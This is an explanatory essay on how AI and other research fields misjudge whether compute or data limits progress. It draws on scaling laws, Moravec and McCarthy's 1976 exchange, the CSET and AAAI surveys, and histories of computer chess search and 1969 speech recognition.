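# How research fields misjudge whether compute or data is holding them back

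## What it means for compute or data to limit a field

When one method gains nothing from more data, another may still improve with it. Researchers sometimes overlook this and conclude that their field does not need more data. People make the same mistake about compute, the arithmetic that machines perform to build and run a system. Laboratories and funders use such conclusions to decide whether to buy machines, collect data or hire people, and forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depend on some view of which of these is scarce.

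### The inputs and the loss

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on examples (the training data), compares its outputs with the right answers and adjusts the parameters to reduce the gap. The loss is a number that measures this gap. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) explains that researchers care about the average loss on examples the model did not train on. When each output is either right or wrong, the loss can be the error rate, which is the share of outputs that are wrong.

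Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Because the model runs on every training example, the total grows with the number of parameters times the amount of data. For language models, the usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. Inference compute is used after training, when the model is run. Scientific American's *Do Chatbots Just Need More Time to ‘Think’?* describes inference as the process by which a trained AI works through new data to perform a task. A model that writes out pages of working before it answers uses far more inference compute than one that answers at once.

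Here, "method" covers a model's architecture (the layout of its computations), its training recipe, and the way people run it afterwards. A change to any of these makes a different method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines "algorithm" almost as broadly, even including how compute is divided between a larger model and more data. An input such as compute, data or research labour is binding when more of it would noticeably improve results, and two inputs can bind at the same time.

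### The scaling curve

A scaling curve shows how a method's error changes as one input grows. A common formula, which Ardalani, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models*, fitted to systems that predict clicks, is

L(x) = αx^(−β) + γ

Here x is the amount of the input and L is the loss. The first term is the part of the loss that more input can remove, and α is its size at x = 1. Each doubling of x multiplies this part by 2^(−β), so the exponent β determines how fast it shrinks. The constant γ is the loss that remains however large x becomes. Extra input reduces the loss substantially while the first term dominates, but hardly at all once L is close to γ.

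Small differences in β greatly change how much data is needed to reduce error. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports exponents for data between 0.07 and 0.35 in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. Halving the removable part of the error takes about seven times the data at 0.35 and about 20,000 times the data at 0.07.

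The formula is a convenient approximation that does not always hold. Viering and Loog report that a power law with a floor often fits well, but they also describe a study of decision trees on 121 datasets in which an exponential curve fitted best in 64 cases and the power law with a floor in 13. They conclude that no single shape fits all learners.

A harder problem is that γ combines two kinds of error. Some comes from the task, such as mislabelled examples or questions that the available information does not settle, and no method can remove it. The rest comes from the method. Hestness and colleagues describe γ, for a model of fixed size, as the error left once the model has exhausted its capacity. A fitted curve gives only the total, so a researcher looking at a plateau cannot tell from the curve how much of the error a different method would remove.

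More compute or data can therefore bring two different returns. The first is how much the current method improves. The second is how much the lowest error that any reachable method could achieve falls, and it can be large even when the first is close to zero. Latent scalability is the difference between the two, meaning the gains from more compute or data that the current method does not produce but a reachable change of method would. Misdiagnosis means seeing that an input does not limit a field's current method and concluding that it does not limit the field.

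### An invented example

In a made-up example, the errors of two methods depend on compute, C, measured in arbitrary units. Method A has error 0.20 + 0.60·C^(−0.5), and Method B has error 0.05 + 0.95·C^(−0.2).

| Compute C | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.206 | 0.201 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.201 | 0.110 |

A field that uses A and has reached C = 10,000 is close to A's error floor of 0.20. A hundred times more compute would lower its error by only about half a percentage point, so its members see no use for more compute. Suppose someone proposes B and tests it at only C = 100. B makes nearly 17 more mistakes per hundred than A, so the field drops it.

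Suppose instead that the field gives B a full trial at C = 10,000. The error falls from 0.206 to 0.201, which hardly justifies the effort of switching. Keeping A and using a hundred times the compute also gives 0.201. Each change looks nearly worthless alone, but together they bring the error down to 0.110. To match B's error at C = 10,000, A would need about 1.1 million units of compute, or roughly 110 times as much. Researchers call this factor B's compute-equivalent gain. Once B's error is below 0.20, no amount of compute would let A match it.

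### Four forms of the error

The field in the example mistakes the limit of its method for the limit of the field. Sometimes even the method could still improve with more data. In *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill studied programs that choose between words people confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two". They first trained the best program then known for the task on up to a million words, the customary amount, and remarked that the resulting curve might suggest only minor gains from more. They then assembled a billion words, and accuracy kept rising, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the corpus size. The worst of their five programs with about 20 million words beat the best with one million. These gains required no new methods. The way people plot such curves may be part of the problem, since Viering and Loog note that an ordinary linear axis can hide small but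 real improvements.

Rejecting a better method after a small trial is a separate mistake. In 1993, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues warned in *Learning Curves* against picking whichever classifier does best on a reduced dataset. They illustrated this with a case in which the best classifier at 10,000 examples is the wrong choice for anyone with more than 15,000. Learning curves often cross like this. In one comparison that Viering and Loog describe, the curves for logistic regression, a simple method, and decision trees, a more flexible one, crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with decision trees ahead when data was plentiful. One of Banko and Brill's programs, which just counted neighbouring words, was among the best with a million words of training data and the worst with a billion.

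Poor tuning can make a small trial even more misleading. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many different hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). Only 7.9% of the settings came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They found no reliable scaling curve when they tried 4 or 16 settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. A new method tested in only a few runs on a small model may therefore lose because nobody found good settings for it.

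Small trials can still be useful. When Hestness and colleagues changed architectures and optimizers, the curves mostly moved up or down and kept the same exponent, and two power laws that differ only in α never cross. If every change of method were like that, the method that won a small trial would also win a larger one. The invented example depends on A and B having different exponents and floors, and only experiments can show how often real methods differ in that way.

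A field can also spend an input in the wrong proportion. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the loss of a language model with N parameters and D training tokens as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the part that no model removes, and A and B are fitted constants. If D stays fixed while N grows, the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β. That level looks like a floor to anyone who varies only the size of the model, yet more data would lower it. The speech experiments of Hestness and colleagues show the reverse case: a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while a model with 87 million kept close to the overall trend for much longer.

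In language modelling, this mistake wasted compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised that developers with ten times more compute should make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Most developers of large models then trained on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of model size. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they used the same amount of compute as Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as much data. The smaller model, Chinchilla, did better on a large range of tests. A shortage of data had been limiting the larger models, and the 2020 rule for dividing compute had obscured this.

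Lastly, there may be a way of using compute or data that nobody in the field has tried. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026) recalled that the yearly contest between poker programs became a competition over model size, before his own work showed how much a program gains from planning during play. Language models followed a similar course. Developers spent rapidly growing sums on training, while an answer cost less than a penny to produce. OpenAI's o1 then took seconds to answer a question, its successor o3 took minutes, and by 2026 systems built around such models worked for days or weeks. Even if an earlier attempt to use more compute at answer time had failed, it would have been weak evidence that more compute couldn't help, because the result depends on the method. Brown pointed out that collecting many answers and choosing the most common one stops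 helping before 100 samples. Liu explains in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on the lecture, that the samples tend to repeat one another's mistakes and that the right answer is not always the most common. Longer chains of reasoning kept improving results where this kind of voting no longer did.

### When a judgement counts as a misdiagnosis

A field can need better methods and still benefit from more data. Banko and Brill examined by hand a sample of the errors that one program still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained an informative word that did not appear in the training data, so more data might have helped. In 42%, the features that the program used could not settle the choice, so more data of the same kind would have changed nothing. A researcher who studied only the second group would have correctly asked for better methods, but should not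 have stopped collecting text.

Whether someone misdiagnosed a field's limit depends first on what they claimed. Ardalani and colleagues wrote that adding parameters was "out of steam" for "the model architecture under study", a claim about one method's fitted floor that leaves other architectures open. Saying that more data is unaffordable is not a misdiagnosis either, because it is a judgement about price. Correctly written text supplied the answers for word choice free of charge, but Banko and Brill estimated that checking grammatical labels for a billion words by hand would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million, which they called clearly not feasible.

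The later success must also have depended on the compute or data said to be lacking. If a new method does better at every scale and gains no more from compute than the old one did, compute was not limiting the field, and those who said so were right.

The better method also has to have been within reach at the time. In Latent Space's 2025 interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that the idea of reasoning models could have come somewhat earlier, but that extra thinking would have added almost nothing to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A sceptic who dismissed long computation at answer time in 2019 was right about the models of that year. Brown added that much of this seems obvious in retrospect but was hard to recognise at the time, even for a colleague who had seen the early results inside OpenAI.

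The only fair way to assess a judgement about what limits a field is against the evidence available when it was made. Some of that evidence took little compute to collect. Cortes and colleagues proposed measuring errors at several moderate training-set sizes, fitting power laws and extrapolating. They applied this to two networks that read handwritten digits, and predicted that the new one would make less than half the errors of the old when trained on all 60,000 examples. Three weeks of training confirmed the prediction. Measuring at several sizes would also have helped the invented field. At C = 1,000, method A still has the lower error, 0.22 against B's 0.29, but over the last tenfold increase in compute B's error has dropped by 0.14 and A's by only 0.04, so anyone who had run B at both sizes would have had a reason to try a third.

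Extrapolation has limits, however, and some researchers who turned out to be wrong did not have the evidence to know better. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to independent sets of 128 small runs and found that the curves agreed near the data but their estimated floors varied widely. When they compared two placements of a component in the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the predicted winner at very large scale depended on whether they let the two designs have different floors. A researcher with only small runs could not have known which floor was lower.

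The developers who followed the advice of 2020 have a similar defence, because they relied on a published measurement. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the measurement's error to using one training length and one learning-rate schedule for every model, and noted that most of the runs behind it were small. The developers misjudged how much data they needed, but they did not base that judgement on a plateau in their own method's performance.

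## What researchers have said was holding them back

Researchers have rarely had a scaling curve to show what was limiting their field. Most judged from experience, and they often disagreed. In May 1976 Hans Moravec, a doctoral student at Stanford, argued that progress in artificial intelligence was disappointing largely because its computers were about a million times too weak. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran the laboratory where Moravec worked, wrote back that he doubted it.

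### Moravec's estimate

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated how much computation human vision does. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the eye's output as a million-point picture, renewed ten times a second. In the retina, a thin layer of neurons applies one simple operation to the whole picture, such as picking out edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as that layer. If it works as intensively as the retina, the visual system applies a thousand operations to each picture, or 10,000 a second.

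He compared this with the PDP-10, the mainframe computer then typical of the major AI laboratories. A carefully written program needed at least ten seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points, which is a sixteenth of a million. A full million points would take 160 seconds. The gap is therefore

10,000 ÷ (1/160) = 1,600,000

Moravec then lowered it to about 100,000, since a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

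He made a separate estimate for the whole nervous system, based on how many different states a machine can reach in a given time. Every microsecond or so, the PDP-10 could execute any of 2^27 combinations of instruction, register and memory location, which comes to 27 million bits a second, or about 8.5 million after allowing for sequences of instructions that end in the same result. He assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to switch once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. He called the ratio "about a million", although 40 trillion divided by 8.5 million is nearly five million.

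These figures are rough, and Moravec admitted that some of his assumptions could be disputed. But his estimate for the computer was also generous, because researchers shared the machine with other users and often wrote in languages that ran slowly on it. He reckoned that one person might get only 10,000 bits a second in practice.

Moravec thought the shortage of computing power was "distorting our work, creating problems where there are none". He said researchers spent years looking for ways to solve problems with little computation, even without evidence that such ways existed. He compared them to people trying to design an ideal aircraft from first principles without a decent engine. With more computing power, researchers could build several crude systems, compare them by experiment and improve the best. On this view, a faster computer would help researchers find better methods as well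 as run the ones they had.

Moravec offered several reasons why so few researchers mentioned such an obvious shortage of computing power. He recalled that in the early days many had suspected their machines were too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and better hardware would soon make up the difference. When results stayed poor, he wrote, they kept quiet about the problem. He blamed wishful thinking, a feeling that nobody could do anything about it, and a fear that funders would decide AI was impractical and cut their money. He also blamed snobbery. Many leading figures wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where the great achievement is to discover the laws, and they looked down on the suggestion that the remaining problems were ones of engineering and scale.

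Moravec was trying to persuade, and his only evidence for these motives was his own acquaintance with the field. Still, if he was even partly right, historians can't take researchers' silence in those years as a sign that they had enough computing power.

### McCarthy's reply

In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision, even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. But he conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include the million-fold increase".

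These positions are compatible. A sufficiently good program might run on a 1976 computer and yet be so hard to find that people would achieve the same result sooner with a faster machine. McCarthy's doubt about current ideas concerned methods, and it leaves open how much computing a better method would need. His confidence in existing computers concerned the best program anyone could ever write, so nobody can refute it by pointing to later systems that used far more computation. A program that needs less might still exist. His claim is also little help to a laboratory deciding what to buy.

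Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that only the lack of computing power made them impractical. McCarthy called this "simply false" and, in his most useful objection, proposed a way to check it. By Moravec's figures, fully processing one picture would take a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, or a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model, the KL-10, would take about nine hours. So if a brute-force solution to vision existed, somebody should have been able to demonstrate it, even if it ran slowly.

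Nobody could demonstrate a working program, even a slow one, so the field did need better methods. But speed may still have mattered, because a person who waits two days for the result on a single picture can test very few designs, and Moravec's main argument was that researchers would find the right program by trying many.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec expected the price of computing to fall so quickly that the gap could close within a decade. Prices did fall, but AI researchers did not get faster machines because they had less money to spend on each one. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated that from 1960 to 1990 the typical AI program ran at about one MIPS (a million instructions per second). In the mid-1960s, laboratories used defence money to buy computers costing $10 million. They used $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s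 and $10,000 workstations by the end of the decade. The main visible exception was chess, which attracted large computer companies and designers of special hardware.

The computing power available to each program then rose to 10 MIPS in 1993 and over 100 MIPS in 1997. Moravec wrote that in those same years, machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) describes how opinion divided during the stall. AI laboratories commonly held that, with the right program, readily available computers could match any human skill. This seemed obvious in the 1950s, when one computer did the arithmetic of thousands of clerks, and was still defensible in the 1970s, when programs for logic and games performed at a modest human level. People who worked on vision and robots had a different impression, because a single image filled the memory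 of their one-MIPS machines and serious analysis of it took hours. Researchers in the same field, with similar computers, disagreed about whether those computers were adequate, depending on the kind of problem they worked on.

The timing of the recovery supports Moravec, but it is weak evidence on its own because methods also changed in the 1990s, including those used in his own robots. Detailed three-dimensional maps of a room had for years seemed to require far too much computation. In 1992 his group found shortcuts that reduced the computation a hundredfold, and by 2000 a 1,000-MIPS computer could update such a map about once a second. That computer would have needed well over a minute per update with the old method, and a one-MIPS machine would have needed more than a quarter of an hour even with the new one.

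His estimate of the computing power needed also changed. The PDP-10 ran at roughly one MIPS, so a millionfold increase meant about a million MIPS. By 1998 he put the human brain at 100 million MIPS. He had good reason to say that computers were much too slow for vision, but his estimate of the shortfall was uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Sutton, Brooks and Hooker

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers undervalue computation because they usually work as if the amount available to them were fixed. The natural way to improve a system is then to build in human knowledge of the subject, which always helps at first and is satisfying to do. But far more computation becomes available "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project". The hand-built system stops improving, and its complications make it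 harder to adapt. A more general method, based on search or learning, then overtakes it. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

If Sutton is right, researchers can judge each of their projects correctly and still misjudge what is holding back their field. Building knowledge into a system may be the better choice over three years on a fixed machine. Researchers go wrong when they assume the same holds over a decade in which computing power grows a thousandfold.

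However, he chose successes as his examples and did not look for cases in which people applied much more computation and got little for it, so the examples cannot show how often the lesson holds. He also wrote that hand-built knowledge in speech recognition proved a waste of effort once researchers had far more computing power and "a means was found to put it to good use". That phrase omits how much research it took to find the means.

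The roboticist Rodney Brooks took up this point within a week in *A Better Lesson*, objecting to the fashion for using learning networks and massive computing power in place of specialised structures. *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019) summarised his objection by saying that none of Sutton's examples is a case of pure search and learning, because people had to design the systems that made search and learning succeed. Sutton's own account of vision supports Brooks. Sutton wrote that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". People had to devise convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image so that the network does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner.

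Brooks's objection weakens the claim that human design doesn't matter, but it does little to weaken the claim that researchers underestimate computation. When a new design lets a system benefit from a larger computer, both are necessary, and there is no good way to decide which deserves the credit.

Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* describes a different bias. The title refers to cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost out for decades. Researchers had the main algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time ran them poorly, and the networks took off only after people moved them onto graphics chips designed for video games. Disappointing results from a neural network in 1990 therefore didn't show how well neural networks could work on other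 hardware. The same bias can now favour neural networks, since manufacturers design chips for them and an unusual idea may run badly on those chips.

Hooker is skeptical of simply building bigger models. In a 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argued that the relationship between training compute and performance had become highly uncertain and was changing fast. This is consistent with the earlier essay, because if the dominant method succeeds partly because it suits current chips, its gains from scaling are a poor guide to what other methods could do with the same amount of compute.

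### The CSET survey of 2022

Moravec, McCarthy, Sutton and Brooks were prominent people with strong views. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, asked a wider range of researchers what limited their work. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) describe the method most fully in *Resource Democratization*. CSET collected addresses for 27,172 authors at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Because this list leaned towards universities, CSET added 3,894 people in AI jobs in industry. It piloted the survey in spring 2022, sent out the main version in June and ran a small follow-up in July.

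Gelles and colleagues received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry. They gave no response rate, but if everyone on both lists received an invitation, fewer than 2% answered. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the archive of the project's materials, lists another 47 responses from personal networks. Adding them changed none of the core results, but people who ignored the invitation might still have answered differently.

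CSET asked respondents about the project from the previous five years that they thought had contributed most to their field. Ninety per cent said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success. Fewer said the same of large amounts of compute (52%) or unique data (51%). CSET then asked what they would spend the extra money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. Roughly a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

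The answers about changed plans were more mixed. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected one for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute. Lack of compute and lack of researchers did not differ significantly as reasons for revising projects. Lack of compute seems to have changed how people did a project more often than whether they did it.

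CSET also asked what had driven AI progress over the past decade and what would drive it over the next. Respondents rated each factor separately. These are the shares who strongly agreed:

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

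Compute fell from first place to fourth and algorithms rose from last to first, the only two changes that were statistically significant. In its report on the survey, quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin in *The AI innovation race*, CSET warned that the forecast "could be a reflection of the researchers' own interests", because researchers find progress through new ideas more interesting than through larger machines. That may be so, but respondents did not have to choose between algorithms and compute, and someone who expects better algorithms to matter most may still expect them to run on much larger computers.

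The sharpest differences were between heavy and light users of compute. Heavy users were more worried about getting enough in future and had more often changed their plans for lack of it. They also attributed more progress to compute, both past and future. CSET added that they more often made compute their top budget priority. Whether respondents worked in academia or industry mattered much less. Academics reported spending less money than people in industry but using graphics processors for a similar number of hours, although Gelles and colleagues pointed out that the academics' processors may have been cheaper and slower. More academics said that their needs had outgrown their access, yet they were not significantly more worried about the future.

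Gelles and colleagues concluded that most researchers were not mainly constrained by compute. They said compute did constrain progress on large "foundation models", the general-purpose models behind chatbots, but thought this affected only a small minority of researchers. Musser, the CSET report's lead author, wrote in The Hill in 2023 that policy should not respond only to "a few important but anomalous language models".

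That advice is sensible for a government deciding how to support the average researcher. It is a poor guide to what limits progress in AI as a whole, because a survey gives every respondent equal weight and some researchers contribute more to progress than others. If a few groups with a lot of compute produce most of the gains in capability, compute can be the scarcest input for the field even when most researchers are more concerned about other things.

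### The AAAI question of 2025

In a later and better-known survey on a different subject, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of researchers, polled its community for a report on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) counted 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students. The report states that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

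The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and only 31% chose robots and other embodied AI.

More importantly, AAAI asked whether scaling current approaches would be enough to reach AGI, a very distant goal, whereas CSET had asked which inputs limited people's current projects. Two researchers might both tell AAAI that current approaches will never reach AGI because some essential idea is missing, but one might believe that the missing idea will need a thousand times more compute and the other that it will need less. Other responses suggest that many people had a change of method in mind. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

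The meaning of "current AI approaches" was also changing while AAAI prepared the report, between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. OpenAI's o1, which uses much more inference compute on each answer, came out during that time. TechSpot's news article on the survey, *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, listed extra thinking time among the cheaper alternatives to scaling. A respondent who saw it that way could have told AAAI that scaling would fail while expecting large gains from more compute at answer time.

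### What such answers measure

CSET's researchers had expected their respondents to put compute above everything else, but the respondents did not. In an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita said they thought this was because academics without much compute had already settled into subfields and projects that did not need it. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things" and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects.

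When researchers say what is holding them back, they are mostly reporting how much an input would help with their current method and project. They choose both partly according to what they can afford. A researcher who can't train a large model picks a question that needs only a small one, and can then truthfully report that compute is not the problem. Heavy users of compute have chosen methods that need a lot of it, so they want more. Neither group is reporting what the field could achieve with a different method. Gelles and Kinoshita said their findings did not rule out that more compute would let people solve problems that are now out of reach.

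Papers on foundation models show a similar adjustment. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 such papers from academia and 1,425 from industry at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Most of them used openly available models such as Llama. A university group that could never afford to train such a model can still study one that a company has released. The group may have all the compute its study requires but lack good ideas or assistants. An outsider can learn very little from that about what it took to create the model.

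People may also misjudge effects within their own work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed people about how much AI had raised the value of their work. Respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people's impressions of how AI affected their productivity did not match measurements. The survey was about the usefulness of AI, not research bottlenecks, but its respondents had experience of what they were estimating, whereas most researchers who say what ten times the compute would do for them have never had that much.

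Researchers answer differently when the question is more hypothetical. Gelles and colleagues mention a 2019 survey in which Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked experts how unlimited compute would affect AI progress. A majority predicted an increase of 50% or more. This question is closer to one about latent scalability, since researchers with unlimited compute would not keep to methods designed to use little of it. But experts have to guess which methods researchers would use instead and how well those would work.

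## Case histories from chess, speech, translation and genetics

Leading figures in computer chess, speech recognition, machine translation and psychiatric genetics argued at some point that more compute or data would achieve little, but all four fields later advanced by using far more. In genetics the increase was nearly enough on its own, whereas the speech recognisers of 1969 could have done almost nothing with extra compute or data.

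### Selective and full-width search in chess

A chess program looks ahead by trying moves, then replies, then replies to those. The number of positions multiplies with every ply (one move by one side), so the program stops at some depth and scores each final position with a formula that counts pieces and other features. A full-width program considers every legal move down to that depth. A selective program considers only moves that look plausible, which lets it search those lines more deeply.

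In the early 1970s most strong chess programs were selective, and they had stopped improving. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion studying for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) that nobody could extend the structure of the best existing programs to master level. In his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), he noted that a 1967 program by Richard Greenblatt had reached a rating just below the median for human tournament players, and that no program had since held a rating above that class. He took this as a sign that the usual design was near its limits.

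He supported this with a calculation. In his experience, a master must look 14 or more ply ahead at least once a game. Programs managed about five, and each further two ply multiplied the time by about 20, so reaching 14 would take 20^4.5, or roughly 700,000, times as long. Berliner dismissed the idea in two sentences and recommended the opposite approach, with ten or more times as much analysis of each position and trees of at most 5,000 positions. To reach 14 ply within that limit, a program would have to follow fewer than 1.9 moves per position on average, compared with five or six in existing programs. His own program, CAPS-II, regularly looked 10 ply ahead in tactical problems, but he admitted that it did not play good chess.

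Berliner also described a flaw that he called the horizon effect. Suppose a program that searches five ply ahead is about to lose its queen, but can delay the capture to the seventh ply by first giving up a pawn. The capture is then beyond the program's search, so the program gives up the pawn and counts the queen as safe. Searching deeper only moves the horizon further away. The flaw is real, but Berliner had no deep-searching program to test, so he couldn't show how often it would make one lose.

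He did have tournament results in which selective programs had beaten full-width ones, but they were out of date by the time he finished the thesis in March 1974. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University had won the first three US computer championships, from 1970 to 1972, with a selective program. In 1973 they rewrote it to use full-width search, and the new version, Chess 4.0, won that August. Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes their explanation. They had grown dissatisfied with the program's method of choosing plausible moves, and a suggestion from a colleague, Peter Frey, persuaded them to drop it, although the replacement looked more primitive. The old code was also so messy that they had trouble finding its evaluation function.

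They made the change for practical reasons, without a theory about compute. *Chess 4.5* (Slate and Atkin, 1988) records that their program came second in both the US championship and the first world championship in 1974. Later versions won the world title in 1977 and brought their total to eight of the first ten US championships.

The program's success was partly due to faster computers, since it ran on Control Data supercomputers, and partly to other improvements, such as a table of positions already examined, which saved it from analysing them twice. Speed alone would have helped the selective programs less, because a program that initially discards the right move cannot recover it by searching the other moves further. Full-width search removed that source of error, so extra speed could keep improving play for much longer. The better method had been available since 1950, when Claude Shannon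 described both approaches.

### Belle against itself

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built Belle, a full-width program with custom hardware. In 1980 it tied for first in the world championship with Chaos, one of the last selective programs, and won the playoff convincingly. *Computer Chess and Search* describes this as perhaps the best evidence until then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge, and adds that AI researchers were still slow to accept the idea. One playoff is weak evidence, particularly when one side has custom hardware.

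Thompson's own experiments were much more informative. He had Belle play against copies of itself that differed only in how many ply they searched. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collected the results of these and similar experiments by others:

| Published | Program | Depths compared (ply) | Rating gain per extra ply | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 3–8 | 246 | 20 |
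| 1983 | Belle | 4–9 | 217 | 20 |
| 1990 | Hitech | 4–9 | 195 | 16 |
| 1990 | Lotech | 4–9 | 232 | 16 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 3–9 | 200 | 80 |

The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a player 200 points ahead of an opponent should score about 76% of the available points. A gain of 246 points corresponds to about 80%.

These figures amount to a scaling curve, since only the amount of search changed and strength rose by a similar amount at each step. If each ply multiplies the work by five or six, as in the programs Berliner examined, Belle gained between about 85 and 105 points for every doubling of speed. Anyone could then estimate how much faster a machine had to be to reach a given rating. Thompson later recalled roughly calculating that a program that searched 12 or 13 ply would be in contention for the world title. Going from Belle's eight ply to 12 would take between 600 and 1,300 times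 as much computation. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined between 100 and 200 million a second and typically searched about 12 ply, with extra depth along forcing lines.

The prediction was more accurate than the data behind it could justify. Heinz complained that none of the early experiments had enough games per match to measure the differences reliably. By his formula, a version that scores 15½ out of 20 could be anywhere from about 65 to 540 rating points stronger than its opponent. Thompson's 100 games in 1982 showed that an extra ply helped a great deal on average, but not whether the gain shrank at greater depths. The 1983 results suggested that it did, from about six ply onwards. Games between near-identical programs may also exaggerate how much a gain is worth against other opponents.

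Heinz eventually found diminishing returns for one program, with 95% confidence. He ran 17,150 games with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, at depths from five to 12 ply. As the search got deeper, the stronger version won less often and drew more. Researchers had expected this flattening for two decades, but the stronger version kept its advantage at every depth, so extra speed still helped.

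Berliner had ruled out deeper search in 1974, but by the late 1980s his own group was running Hitech, a chess machine that relied on it. Lotech, a version of Hitech with some of its chess knowledge removed, seems to have gained more from each extra ply than the full version did, though matches of 16 games are too short to prove this. If the difference is real, a team that had spent years adding knowledge to its program would have measured a smaller return to search than a team with a cruder program.

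### Pierce's letter on speech recognition

John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in 1969. In its abstract, reproduced in slides from IEEE (2021), Pierce conceded that the field had glamour and money but called its results "less glamorous". He wrote that general-purpose recognition seemed far away and special-purpose recognition seemed severely limited. He put the best results at about 95% accuracy, for small vocabularies and few speakers.

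Pierce thought a lack of understanding was holding speech recognition back. Furui (2015), in a Japanese essay also called *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises his argument. People hear only a little of what others say and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce inferred that general speech recognition would require a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. He considered the research of the time a deception and a waste of money that had produced no solid knowledge.

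He made observations about people but did not measure how recognition changed with faster computers or more recordings. Furui writes that the letter led to a judgement that the research was pointless, and that Bell Labs stopped the work for several years, until Fumitada Itakura, on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it. While the work was stopped, Bell Labs could not produce results that might have shown the decision was wrong.

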